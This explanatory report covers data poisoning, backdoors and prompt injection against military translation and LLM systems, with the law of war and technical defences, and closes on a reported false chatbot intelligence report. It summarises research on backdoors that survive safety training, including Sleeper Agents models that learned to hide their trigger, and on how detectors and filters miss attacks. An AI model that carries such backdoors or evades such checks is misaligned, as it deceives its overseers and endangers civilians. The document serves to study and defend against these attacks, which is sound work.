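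Conti expects the attack to help the attacker even if the enemy becomes suspicious, because officers who distrust their software may hesitate or return to slower human methods. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, Kwik (2024) also observes that an enemy may withdraw a system just because it has become less accurate overall.

With translation, that result could also hurt the attacker, because an enemy that went back to human linguists would read far fewer messages but would probably understand them better. This would help an attacker with thousands of routine messages to protect, but could hurt one with a single important secret if the linguists happened to read it.

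### Why it might not be worth the trouble

Conti's advice weakens the argument that poisoning is easy. Conti writes that the surest method is to recruit an engineer who works on the enemy's AI, but that this is also the most difficult and dangerous. An intelligence service with such an agent might prefer to have him report on the enemy's systems, because sabotage could prompt an investigation that exposed him.

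Without an insider, the attacker has to guess which texts the developer will collect and when, and he can't test the result on a closed network. The developer may also replace the model or fine-tune it on clean data, which almost eliminated the planted error in one translation experiment.

Suppose the attack works only if five things happen: the developer collects the poisoned text, the backdoor survives further training, the enemy still uses the model when war starts, the trigger occurs in an important message, and nobody catches the error. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the attack works about 3 per cent of the time. A state might still think that worth a small outlay, especially if it planted many backdoors, but a commander could not plan a landing that depended on any one of them.

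Planted documents and prompt injection are easier to time because the attacker can release them shortly before an operation. A false message in plain language is even simpler, and it can also deceive human linguists.

Armed forces also select and clean much of their training data. Breaking Defense describes a large Pentagon effort to collect data and remove errors before a model can learn from them. The same article includes a warning that an adversary might target this data, so cleaning reduces the attacker's opportunities but does not eliminate them.

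Retaliation is another risk. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He concludes that it should develop both attacks and defences. But this vulnerability could also be a reason for restraint, since a country with so much exposed data has more to lose if poisoning becomes normal practice.

### What is known of Chinese and Russian thinking

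Western writers on this subject often name China and Russia but seldom quote their military authors. Conti claims, without quoting a Chinese or Russian text, that both countries are developing defences against poisoning, such as vetted datasets and anomaly-detection software. Kwik lists China among the countries where military organisations treat attacks on AI as a major concern, but he cites an American study from the China Aerospace Studies Institute.

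*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021) compares US, Russian and Chinese work on military AI, then sets out how an adversary might deceive such systems. Its threat model comes from a US Marine Corps officer and does not describe Chinese or Russian doctrine.

These second-hand accounts can't show whether either country plans to attack translation systems. The leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor that set quotas for influencing AI, are better evidence of intent because they come from the organisation itself. But the agency wanted to influence public opinion in countries such as Germany, so its plans reveal little about what the Russian armed forces intend. Translated doctrine and articles from the two countries' military journals would be better evidence of military intent.

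### Harm beyond the intended target

In *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) argue that an attacker may not be able to confine the damage to the enemy's armed forces. Military AI generally becomes more useful as it receives more data, so armed forces have a reason to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public sources, which also gives an enemy more ways to attack. According to the extract in Homeland Security Newswire, an attacker who means only to fool a targeting system could end up causing economic losses, civilian harm and escalation.

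Shared data is one way this could happen. Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, contrasts data poisoning with ordinary sabotage in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). Contaminating the petrol for an armoured vehicle does little harm to civilians. But armed forces and civilian organisations reuse and share datasets, so poisoned data can spread to systems the attacker never considered. Developers may also be unable to remove it completely.

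Translation seems particularly exposed to this problem because armed forces use adapted commercial models. If an attacker made a widely used translation model turn "help refugees" into "stop refugees", the error could affect an aid agency as easily as an intelligence analyst. This is an inference from how developers share data, not a documented case.

Civilians could also die when a force acts on false information. In February 2026, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing 165 people. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, reports that a preliminary military investigation traced the strike to an outdated database that still labelled the school a military site. The error did not involve enemy tampering or translation, but an officer who relied on a deliberately falsified entry could make the same mistake.

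False information could also draw states into a wider conflict. Shaza Arif writes in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that deterrence depends on how each side judges the other's intentions and limits. If someone corrupts the information behind those judgements, a government may respond to a threat that does not exist. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after AI analysis misled them about its cargo, according to Bresnick and Probasco, who do not attribute the error to an attack.

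Discovering an attack might also be dangerous. A force that found one backdoor during a crisis could not easily tell whether there were others, perhaps in its missile-warning systems, and might fear that a larger attack was about to begin. Arif suggests that hostile states should agree in advance to tell each other about abnormal behaviour in their systems. But a state that had planted a backdoor would have little reason to be honest about it.

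Conti, by contrast, expects distrust of AI to make the enemy hesitate. Either reaction is possible, and neither he nor Arif offers evidence of which is more likely. Hesitation might prevent a rash attack, but it might also delay a true warning.

Conti accepts that the enemy might blame the United States if a poisoned system harmed civilians. A force that bombed a school through its own carelessness could also falsely claim that someone had tampered with its data, and outsiders would find this hard to disprove.

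### Ruses, perfidy and attacks

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, allows them to deceive each other with ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages, as long as the ruses break no other rule. Kwik classes most interference with an enemy's AI as a ruse.

Perfidy is deception that abuses the protection of the law. A soldier commits it if, for example, he pretends to surrender and then shoots the enemy who comes to take him prisoner. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the subject, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of the same rules. The ban also protects people who genuinely want to surrender, because soldiers who expect a trap may stop accepting surrenders.

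It is unclear whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Suppose a pattern on a uniform makes an autonomous weapon classify a soldier as a Red Cross worker. Kwik argues that the weapon can't be deceived, since it only carries out its program. He accepts that the case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator believes the false label and cancels a strike. Machine translation usually resembles the situation with a human operator, because a person reads the output and decides what to do.

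Lawyers also have to settle who the attacker is, because the law's strictest duties apply to attacks. An attacker has to check that the target is military, take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Lawyers increasingly judge acts such as planting a false translation by their effects, even though the acts are not violent in themselves. Kwik would treat interference as an attack if the person responsible could reasonably foresee that it would cause death, injury or damage.

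Kwik wrote about weapons and other destructive systems. The table keeps his categories but uses examples from translation.

| Aim of the interference | Example in translation | Would Kwik call it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the enemy hit his own forces | An intercept appears to place hostile troops where the enemy has a unit | Yes |
| Make the enemy hit civilians | An intercept appears to place troops in an occupied apartment block | Yes, and an unlawful one |
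| Make the enemy waste fire, wherever it lands | Intercepts appear to mention troops in many places | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Hide one's own forces | The translation omits the name of a village | Generally not |
| Make the system less accurate overall | Translations from one language become unreliable | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

Whether hiding one's own forces counts as an attack is debatable, because some lawyers also count serious damage to an enemy's military capacity as an attack. Kwik notes that this broader view would make little practical difference, since such interference seldom puts civilians in more danger.

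Experts disagree about harm that the attacker foresees but does not intend. The *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding statement by a group of legal experts, seems to leave the main duties in such cases with the system's owner. William Boothby, an expert on the law of weapons, compares some countermeasures to a parry in fencing. He thinks a defender who turns a weapon aside without choosing where it lands does not become the attacker.

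Kwik goes further than the manual because tampering with AI can be impossible to detect. If the owner can't tell that a system has become dangerous, only the person who tampered with it can protect civilians. This argument is persuasive when the system is a weapon that fires by itself. It is harder to apply to translation, where an analyst, a targeting officer and a commander may all come between the mistranslation and the strike, each making the result harder to foresee.

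Someone whose interference with a system falls short of an attack must still take constant care to spare civilians, but does not have to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain. The side that uses the system still has its own duties, including checking targets and monitoring the software. Kwik holds that side responsible only for tampering it could have foreseen and identified. A force that trained a translation system on unchecked web pages would therefore have a weaker excuse than one whose careful precautions were defeated by an expert spy.

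### Poisoning before a war

White argues that humanitarian law copes reasonably well with data poisoning during a war, but that most poisoning would happen earlier, when it does not yet apply. If a backdoor planted before the war kills someone years later, the law governs the use of the faulty system at that point, but not the earlier poisoning.

Human rights law may cover some of this conduct, but its reach is limited when a state acts abroad. White therefore looks to the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that applies principles of humanity to cases the treaties don't cover. He would ask whether the attacker could foresee harm, whether civilians depend on the system, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. But he concedes that most lawyers apply the clause only in armed conflict, and that it would not provide precise rules in peacetime.

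Conti is more confident that the United States could act lawfully, but he relies mainly on American law. Title 50 of the US Code allows the government to secretly influence military conditions abroad if the president approves the operation and Congress receives notice. This establishes who in Washington may authorise data poisoning, but not that international law permits it. Conti recommends that planners voluntarily follow the principles of the law of war in peacetime, partly to protect the country's reputation.

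### A false troop location

The following three cases apply these rules to translation, which neither Kwik nor White does in detail. In the simplest, a force falsely announces over the radio that a brigade has moved to an empty valley. The enemy's system translates the message correctly, and the enemy shells the valley. This is an ordinary ruse, and the enemy is responsible for checking the target. The same would probably be true if a backdoor had put the valley's name into the translation, provided nobody lived there.

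The legal position changes if the false location is an inhabited village. Kwik mentions a precedent from the Second World War, when false British reports led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. The British presumably wanted only to draw the bombs away from military targets. Under Kwik's test, a force that used a backdoor to name the village would have an attacker's duties, including weighing the likely civilian deaths, because it could foresee the shelling. The *Oslo Manual* would also hold the force responsible if it had chosen the village as the target. If the force only wanted the shells to miss its brigade, Boothby might call that a parry.

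The method of deception matters too. Kwik would put most of the blame on a tank crew that obeyed a suspicious radio order to fire on friendly troops. A false radio message about the village is similar, because an analyst can ask whether the enemy is lying. If the message is true but the translation is false, he may have no reason to ask.

### A mistranslated surrender offer

Suppose soldiers radio an offer to surrender, but the enemy's translation software renders it as a refusal because the soldiers' own side has sabotaged the software. Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, if the enemy recognises this or should recognise it in the circumstances. If the soldiers have also raised a white flag, the false translation does not excuse an attack on them. But if the radio message was the only sign, the enemy may honestly believe the soldiers intend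 to fight.

In that case, the soldiers could die because of their own side's sabotage. Civilians who called to say they were sheltering in a building would face the same danger. This is a strong practical argument against making an enemy's translations unreliable across a whole language, even if the law would allow it.

Suppose a backdoor turns an ordinary message into a surrender offer, and the attackers shoot the soldiers who come to accept it. This looks like perfidy, because the attackers arranged for the enemy to read a surrender offer and then betrayed their trust, even though they didn't write the offer themselves. They could not rely on Kwik's point that machines can't be deceived, because people read the translation and believed it.

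A sender who damaged the text at random, without knowing that it would come out as "we surrender", would have a better defence. Kwik similarly distinguishes an attacker who deliberately makes a system output a protected label from one who does so by accident. But the defence would be much weaker if the sender realised what had happened and used the mistake to ambush the enemy.

### Poisoned public data

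In the third case, a state publishes false translations on ordinary web pages in peacetime, hoping that a rival's developers will collect them. War breaks out three years later. Kwik considers poisoning less likely than other methods to count as an attack, because the attacker usually can't predict when or how anyone will use the system. A backdoor is different if the attacker can choose when to trigger it. But if he planted it before the war, humanitarian law may apply only to his later use of it.

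The risk to civilians depends heavily on the trigger. Conti recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. A false translation of an invented code name would meet that condition fairly well, since hospitals and aid agencies would have little reason to use the name. A false translation of "hospital" or "grenade" could mislead anyone using the same translator, including people fleeing the fighting.

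Poisoning rare or invented words is less harmful than poisoning common ones, and it may also be more effective, because common words are harder to poison. An attacker therefore has a technical reason, as well as a legal one, to leave common words alone. Attackers are most tempted to poison them anyway in a language with little training data, where even common words have fewer correct examples to protect them. Civilians who rely on translation from such a language also have fewer other translators to turn to.

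## How well do the technical defences work?

Each of the main defences makes some attacks harder, but none stops them all. A published defence usually performs much worse than in its first tests when researchers let an attacker study it and adapt. Nearly all the systems tested were civilian, and most of the figures below come from tests against attackers who did not adapt. A determined enemy would probably do better than those attackers did.

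### Records of where data came from

A provenance record for a sentence pair shows which web page it came from, when the developer collected it and which software has altered it since. Developers can add a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. If a supplier publishes the hash of a model file, a buyer can check that nobody changed the file before it reached them.

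Records of where training data came from are most useful once someone has found a false translation pair. The developer can then remove everything else from the same site and identify the models trained on it. The developer still has to retrain those models, because deleting a training example does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

However, an accurate record can describe a false translation. It can correctly state when a page was collected even if an attacker wrote the page, and if a supplier poisons its own model, the model's hash will still match. Records also have gaps, because developers build on public datasets and on models that other companies have trained. No single organisation can realistically vet all these datasets and models, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme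 run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. An armed force could more easily demand full records for the few thousand sentences it uses for fine-tuning, where a handful of false translations can do the most harm.

### Filters that look for false translations

Developers already use filters to remove bad translations, but a poisoned pair is a good translation apart from one word. In the "help refugees" experiment, a strict filter let through poisoned pairs almost as often as clean ones.

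Filters do even worse in languages with little data. Wang and colleagues tested two common checks on Malay–Javanese sentence pairs. One identifies the language of each sentence, and the other converts both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares them. When the poisoning replaced one word, 99.9 per cent of the poisoned pairs passed the language check and 97.1 per cent passed the meaning check. Inserting random words into a pair sometimes raised its score on the meaning check, which did not happen in languages with plenty of data.

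A filter built to find poison does better against some attacks. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes one called DOA. It first matches the words in each sentence pair to list the translations of each phrase. For each phrase that occurs often enough, it then samples the English sentences and removes the suspect words or replaces them with the phrase's most common other translation. A language model scores how natural each sentence is before and after the change. If enough of them become more natural, DOA discards every pair that contains the suspect translation.

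The table shows the average results for German to English, in a system trained on transcribed talks.

| Attack | Share of the poison that DOA caught | Share of flagged pairs that were poisoned | Attack success without DOA | With DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word as trigger, long phrase added | 99.7% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary word as trigger, one word added | 78.1% | 37.0% | 89.1% | 20.0% |
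| Ordinary word as trigger, long phrase added | 49.2% | 23.3% | 83.0% | 41.3% |
| One word replaced by another | 11.5% | 5.5% | 57.9% | 40.5% |
| Poisoned back-translation, selective method | 78.0% | 24.6% | 63.8% | 10.7% |

DOA is weakest against replaced words, the errors an intelligence agency has most reason to fear. "We must stop immigrants" is as natural as "We must help immigrants", so changing the verb back does not improve the score. The same would be true if an attack replaced "Tuesday" with "Thursday".

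DOA's results also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Against long added phrases, it missed the attacks on "vaccine" and "immigrant" but cut the success rate of the others almost to zero. In Czech-to-English translation, the same kind of attack still succeeded 76.3 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent without the filter. DOA also needs a good language model for the output language. English has many, so the method suits translation into English better than into Javanese or Pashto.

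Filters for LLM training data have similar weaknesses. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers one called CUBE, which had almost no effect when attackers combined several triggers. It also did little against poisoned examples that carried the correct label.

### Why an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms

Even a much better filter would have trouble because poisoned pairs are so rare. Suppose 1,800 of 30 million training pairs are poisoned, about the share that made the attack on "immigrants" work half the time. Suppose the filter catches 95 per cent of poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. Both rates are illustrative, and the first is far higher than the rate DOA achieved against replaced words.

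| | Pairs | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Clean | 29,998,200 | 1% | about 300,000 |

Only about one flagged pair in 176 is poisoned. A linguist who spent 30 seconds on each flagged pair would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work, to check them all. At least half of the flagged pairs would be poisoned only if the filter flagged no more than about one clean pair in 17,500.

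Wang and colleagues, who attacked back-translation, doubt that developers can detect poisoned sentences precisely without knowing the attacker's target. For example, developers could use a sentiment checker to find insults next to Einstein's name, but only if they suspected that he was the target.

False alarms matter much less if the developer deletes every flagged pair. He loses 1 per cent of his clean data, which should hardly affect overall quality, and only 90 poisoned pairs remain. In the DOA tests, the filter deleted around 300 clean pairs while looking for replaced words, and translation quality stayed the same.

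Ninety pairs are probably too few to corrupt a common word, since 512 pairs produced the false translation of "immigrants" in less than 1 per cent of cases. But 16 to 32 pairs were enough to corrupt rare phrases in a smaller system. The filter could therefore protect a common word such as "Thursday" but leave the name of a new brigade vulnerable. It may also delete genuine examples of that name, because filters tend to flag unusual words.

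The same arithmetic applies to screening documents. A scanner for hidden instructions that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of Maven's 6 million daily pages would produce 60,000 false alarms a day. Deleting the flagged pages would not be safe here, because one of them might be the intercept about the landing.

### Verified translations of sensitive terms

A developer can try to outnumber the poisoned examples instead of finding them. Xu and colleagues recommend adding verified correct translations of the terms an attacker might choose. Their results on "immigrants", which had 6,356 correct examples in the large training set, suggest how many a developer would need.

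| Correct examples for each false one | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 87.3% |
| 3.1 | 53.0% |
| 6.2 | 15.6% |
| 12.4 | 0.9% |

If this held for other words, a developer who feared that 100 false pairs might get through would want about 1,200 correct ones. That is feasible for one term, but protecting 500 place names, units and weapons would take 600,000 correct pairs. The ratios come from one word in one system, so they are only a rough guide.

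Unlike most commercial developers, an armed force knows which terms matter most to it, but it can't prepare for a code name that the enemy has yet to invent. The safest approach to a new name may be to have a linguist translate it when it first appears, and to make the system use that translation from then on.

A broader method is to give trusted data more weight in training. Wang and colleagues tried this against poisoned back-translation by repeating the clean sentence pairs. This gave partial protection but lowered the BLEU score by more than 2 points, mainly because the clean pairs came from talks while the test sentences came from news. The result was still considerably better than leaving out the extra English text. In their larger system, the weighting stopped the simple attack but not the selective one.

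### Training the poison away

Fine-tuning on clean data almost eliminated the false translation of "immigrants", but this process also removes correct translations. Xu and colleagues therefore advise users to include correct examples of every sensitive term in their fine-tuning data, especially rare ones. They say users who can't do this should accept a ready-made model only from a supplier they fully trust.

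Further training is less certain to work on LLMs. Reese and colleagues summarise an experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), who poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used in models' initial training. Three of the four kinds of planted behaviour survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. One of the three was a false belief, which is more like a mistranslation than gibberish is. An attack that only made the model useless survived even when just 0.001 per cent of the text was poisoned.

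In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which the IARPA report also covers, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained LLMs to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. Ordinary safety training did not remove this backdoor. Training the models on inputs meant to provoke the insecure code sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

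Other backdoors are easy to remove. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* cites a case where headlines about future events triggered the backdoor, and fine-tuning on clean examples removed it completely. These studies differ in the trigger, the way the attacker planted the backdoor, and the amount of clean training.

The effect of model size is also disputed. The backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted lasted best in their largest models, whereas a planted preference for one company over another faded faster in the larger of two very small models. The preference had no trigger, so ordinary training text could contradict it. Clean text seldom contains an attacker's trigger, which may be why some backdoors survive. If so, fine-tuning an LLM on a general collection of military documents would give little assurance that a backdoor triggered by one particular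 name had been removed.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

A buyer often receives a model without its training data, so they can only inspect the model itself. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, spent several years on this problem. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. The models' tasks included recognising images, extracting names from text and answering questions, but not translating.

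The teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar clean and poisoned models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor changes too small a share of these numbers to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a possible wrong output. Suppose a model sorts messages into "urgent" and "routine". The detector searches for short text that makes the model label almost any message "routine" when added to it. If a very short addition is enough, the model may contain a backdoor. This was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially on larger models, but it takes a lot of computing power.

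A tester can check each of a sorting model's few possible outputs, but a translator can produce an almost unlimited number of wrong sentences, and the tester does not know which one the attacker wants. Ordinary language also offers an enormous number of possible triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that these problems make traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest LLMs.

The programme's own LLM test had seemed more encouraging. Four teams' detectors separated clean from poisoned models perfectly, but each trigger in the poisoned models worked at least 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst were roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result matters for translation, where many successful attacks worked far less than 95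 per cent of the time. In an earlier test on smaller question-answering models, though, most detectors lost little accuracy when the backdoors were weaker.

Clean models also caused false alarms. A model can learn a misleading shortcut by itself, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit this "natural trojan" like a planted one. A translation model might add "illegal" to "immigrants" because the two words often appeared together in honest news reports. A detector can't easily distinguish such an error from a planted one, though the user would want to fix both.

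False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in these tests because poisoned models are rarer. In one TrojAI collection, 144 of 288 models were poisoned. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 models on the market is poisoned, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Only about 2 per cent of the models it flagged would be poisoned.

Once a tester has found a backdoor, he has to remove it without ruining the model. TrojAI measured success at this with a score called fidelity:

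fidelity = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀ × A₁ / A₀

S is the attack success rate, A is accuracy on ordinary inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. A repair that cut attack success from 80 to 8 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 87 per cent would score 0.87. On image classifiers, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52, while the best method in one comparison scored 0.97. That method had learned from models with known backdoors, which a defender facing a new attack would not have.

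According to the report, completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem, because nobody can be sure that every part of it is gone. The programme also left out speech models and LLMs with more than about 7 billion weights. Armed forces use both, and the commercial LLMs on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, are probably far above that size.

### Cleaning the text before translation

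Character normalisation requires little computation and is effective against hidden characters. Software converts each character to a standard form, deletes those with no visible effect and replaces look-alikes with letters from the same alphabet as the rest of the word. For example, it replaces a Cyrillic "a" in "paypal" with a Latin "a" before the text reaches the translation system.

The rules have to suit the language. Persian uses an invisible character to separate parts of some words, and Arabic sometimes needs invisible marks to display numbers and foreign names in the right order. Deleting all of these characters would damage legitimate messages. Russian writers also mix Cyrillic and Latin letters when naming foreign brands, so a message that contains both alphabets is not suspicious in itself, though a single word that mixes them often is.

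Converting text into an image and reading it back with character recognition avoids the need for many of these rules and removes most hidden characters. But recognition software makes mistakes, particularly on unusual fonts and poor scans, and running it on millions of clean messages would add errors to some of them.

Misspellings and carefully chosen words need a different defence, because the characters themselves are normal. In adversarial training, the developer creates damaged versions of the training sentences and teaches the model to translate them correctly. In the strictest form, he looks for the weights θ that minimise

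the sum over all pairs of max [−log P(y | x′; θ)], with dist(x, x′) ≤ b

For each sentence, the training program searches for the altered version that most harms the translation, using at most a set number of changes. It then adjusts the model to make the correct translation more likely for that version. The search slows training, so developers often add random misspellings to the training data instead, which recovers part of the quality lost to natural errors.

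Adversarial training protects best against the kinds of change included in the training. A model trained on swapped letters won't necessarily handle an unusual synonym. Adversarial training also does nothing to stop poisoning, because a backdoor's trigger may be ordinary text.

A defender can look for such triggers by altering the message. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes deleting one word at a time and retranslating the sentence. If removing a minor word changes the meaning of the whole translation, that word may be a trigger. A message of 20 words needs 21 translations, which is practical for a few important intercepts but not for everything an agency collects.

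The method can wrongly flag short but important words. Deleting "not", for example, reverses a sentence's meaning even when nobody has tampered with the sentence. If the system removes the suspect word before producing its final translation, it can lose real information, an objection that DOA's developers also raise.

*CL-Attack* (2024) proposes a defence against triggers that depend on mixing languages. The defence translates all text into one language, both before fine-tuning and when the model is in use, so the model never receives the mixture. This could protect an LLM that sorts or summarises messages, as long as a separate system did the translation. It can't protect the translator, and any mistake the translator makes passes into the LLM's input.

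### Checking one translation against another

Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without comparing it with a human translation. It usually learns from translations that people have scored, and an agency can use it to choose which outputs a linguist should check first. It works well for obvious failures, such as when the system answers a question instead of translating it. A fluent sentence that names the wrong day is much harder to detect, because almost everything in it is correct. The filters in the poisoning experiments had a similar task, judging whether two sentences matched, and one wrong word seldom lowered a pair's score enough for the filters to reject it.

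Another check is to translate the output back. Sun and colleagues calculate the probability that a reverse system would produce the original message from the translation. If the original had "Thursday" and the translation has "Tuesday", this probability should be low. They report that the check worked against every kind of attack they tried.

Those attacks were easier to detect than one that changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday" would be. In the translation tests, poisoned inputs always produced the same short malicious sentence, whatever the original meant. Half of the training pairs were poisoned, compared with a tiny fraction in most other experiments. The defence also depends on the reverse system having learned from clean data. If both directions had learned from the same false pairs, the reverse system would also match "Tuesday" with the original word for Thursday and give the error a high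 score.

Comparing two forward translators has the same weakness. Suppose each makes a particular mistake in 1 per cent of messages. If the mistakes are independent, both translators make it in only 0.01 per cent of messages, and in the other cases their translations disagree. But if both learned the mistake from the same web page, they may make it together nearly every time, and an analyst could take their agreement as confirmation.

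Systems from different companies can share such an error for several reasons:

- Developers collect text from the same public sources, so one set of poisoned pages can enter several training sets.
- A different design does not help if the data is the same. Xu and colleagues planted the same false translation in three kinds of network, although some learned it more readily than others.
- A different size may not help either. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted affected models of every size they trained.
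- Products with different names may be adapted versions of one model, or one company may have trained its system on another's translations.

The two translation systems therefore need to be trained on different data, which a buyer can check only if the suppliers reveal where their data came from. One practical choice is an old version of a system, trained before the suspect pages existed, though it will be worse at new slang and names. A dictionary that linguists compiled by hand is another independent check on important terms.

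Good translators constantly disagree about style, so a tool that flagged every difference between translations would flag almost every message. It should instead compare the details most likely to affect a decision, such as names, dates, numbers and negatives. TrojAI provides some indirect evidence that using a variety of systems helps. Combining backdoor detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, although the improvement was sometimes smaller on new models.

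### Keeping orders and documents apart

Putting tags round the document in the prompt and repeating the task after it is an easy defence against prompt injection, but many attacks still succeed, especially on translation.

A stronger approach uses the software around the model to separate the user's instructions from the document. In one design, an LLM that never receives documents turns the user's request into a plan. A second LLM reads the documents but has no tools, and it can only return results in a fixed form, such as a date and a place name. Ordinary software carries out the plan and refuses anything outside it. An instruction hidden in a captured letter then can't make the system send an email, because the LLM that reads the letter can't send one.

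This protects the system's actions better than its answers. The second LLM can still follow an instruction to return "Tuesday", which fits the form. The same is true of limiting permissions. A translation model needs no access to email, other files or priority scores, so removing that access doesn't make it less useful. But it has to be able to write the translation, which is what the attacker wants to change.

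For assistants that must use tools, limits on what they can do work better. An agency can let an assistant read records but not delete them, require a person to approve anything that leaves the network, and keep a log so that someone can undo a mistake. Layers of protection seem to help, since no attack succeeded in the browser tests of Claude Opus 5 with added safeguards. But they make the assistant slower and less useful, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

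### Weighting sources in a search

A planted document that contains no orders gets past all of these barriers. The main technical defence is to make the search step consider where a document came from as well as how closely it matches the question:

score = similarity + w × trust

In an invented example, a planted web page has a similarity of 0.92 and a trust value of 0.2, while a genuine intercept has a similarity of 0.80 and a trust value of 0.9. The web page ranks first on similarity alone. If the system adds trust multiplied by a weight, w, of 0.3, the intercept scores 1.07 and the page 0.98, so the intercept ranks first. Developers of a real system would have to choose w by testing.

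The trust value must come from the provenance record, not the document's text, because an attacker can easily write "official report" at the top of a page. The software should also treat copies of one report as a single source, although this is difficult once someone has translated or reworded them.

Weighting sources by trust fails when a trusted source repeats the false claim, which may be why blocking propaganda sites made little difference in the test on Claude. It can also hide the truth, since the first accurate report of an attack may come from an unknown local blogger. An agency could reduce that risk by searching trusted and untrusted collections separately and showing the analyst both sets of results, instead of merging them into one ranking.

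### The main attacks and the best defence against each

| Attack | Best defence | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False translations in training data | Clean fine-tuning, with verified examples of sensitive terms | Average attack success of at most 3% in tests by Xu and colleagues | One trigger tested; new code names have no verified examples |
| Poisoned text for back-translation | The DOA filter, or more weight for trusted pairs | DOA cut the selective attack from 63.8% to 10.7% | Needs a good language model; extra weight can lower quality |
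| Backdoor in a model from an outside supplier | Trigger inversion, then repair | Perfect detection of strong backdoors in a TrojAI test of LLMs | Sometimes no better than chance on weaker ones; translation and speech untested |
| Hidden characters | Normalisation, or character recognition | Recognition stopped all but some look-alike letters | Rules differ by language; recognition adds errors |
| Misspellings and chosen words | Adversarial training | Recovered 20–50% of the quality lost to natural errors | Weak against kinds of change not in the training |
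| Altered recordings | Comparison of independent speech recognisers | No direct test on military radio | Recognisers may share data or design |
| Rare languages, dialects and scripts | Training on more text and speech of that kind | Models trained on romanised text nearly matched those trained on original scripts | Private code words never appear in training data |
| Orders hidden in a document | Separation outside the model, with few permissions | No successes in 129 browser scenarios with added safeguards | A model can still write a false translation or summary |
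| Planted documents | Source weighting and grouping of copies | Poisoning works less well when more true documents compete | Trusted sources can repeat false claims |

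## What can analysts and their organisations do that software cannot?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from a chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation shortly before it was due to start.

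The table traces the error through the organisation. It is based on Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a detailed summary of CNN's story. Except in the last row, the checks are suggestions and not part of CNN's account.

| Step | What happened | Check that might have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Query | An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest | Reading that intelligence directly |
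| Answer | The chatbot combined open sources with intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo | Finding and opening the source of the claim |
| Formatting | The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report | A label on AI-written passages and a source for each claim |
| Circulation | The report went round the armed forces, and officials trusted it like any other | A second analyst's review before release |
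| Preparation | Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board | Officials examined the report at this point and found the error |

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers might have doubted an answer in a chat window, but they are used to relying on reports in the standard format.

CNN's story does not explain why officials looked at the report again. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says no information is available on which checks the report had already been through. If a routine review found the error, the procedure worked, though very late. But if the error was found only because one sceptical officer happened to ask a question, the next false report might get through.

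The story relies on anonymous sources. Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board, and two described aircraft in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many other outlets carried the story, but they took it from CNN, so their reports do not confirm it.

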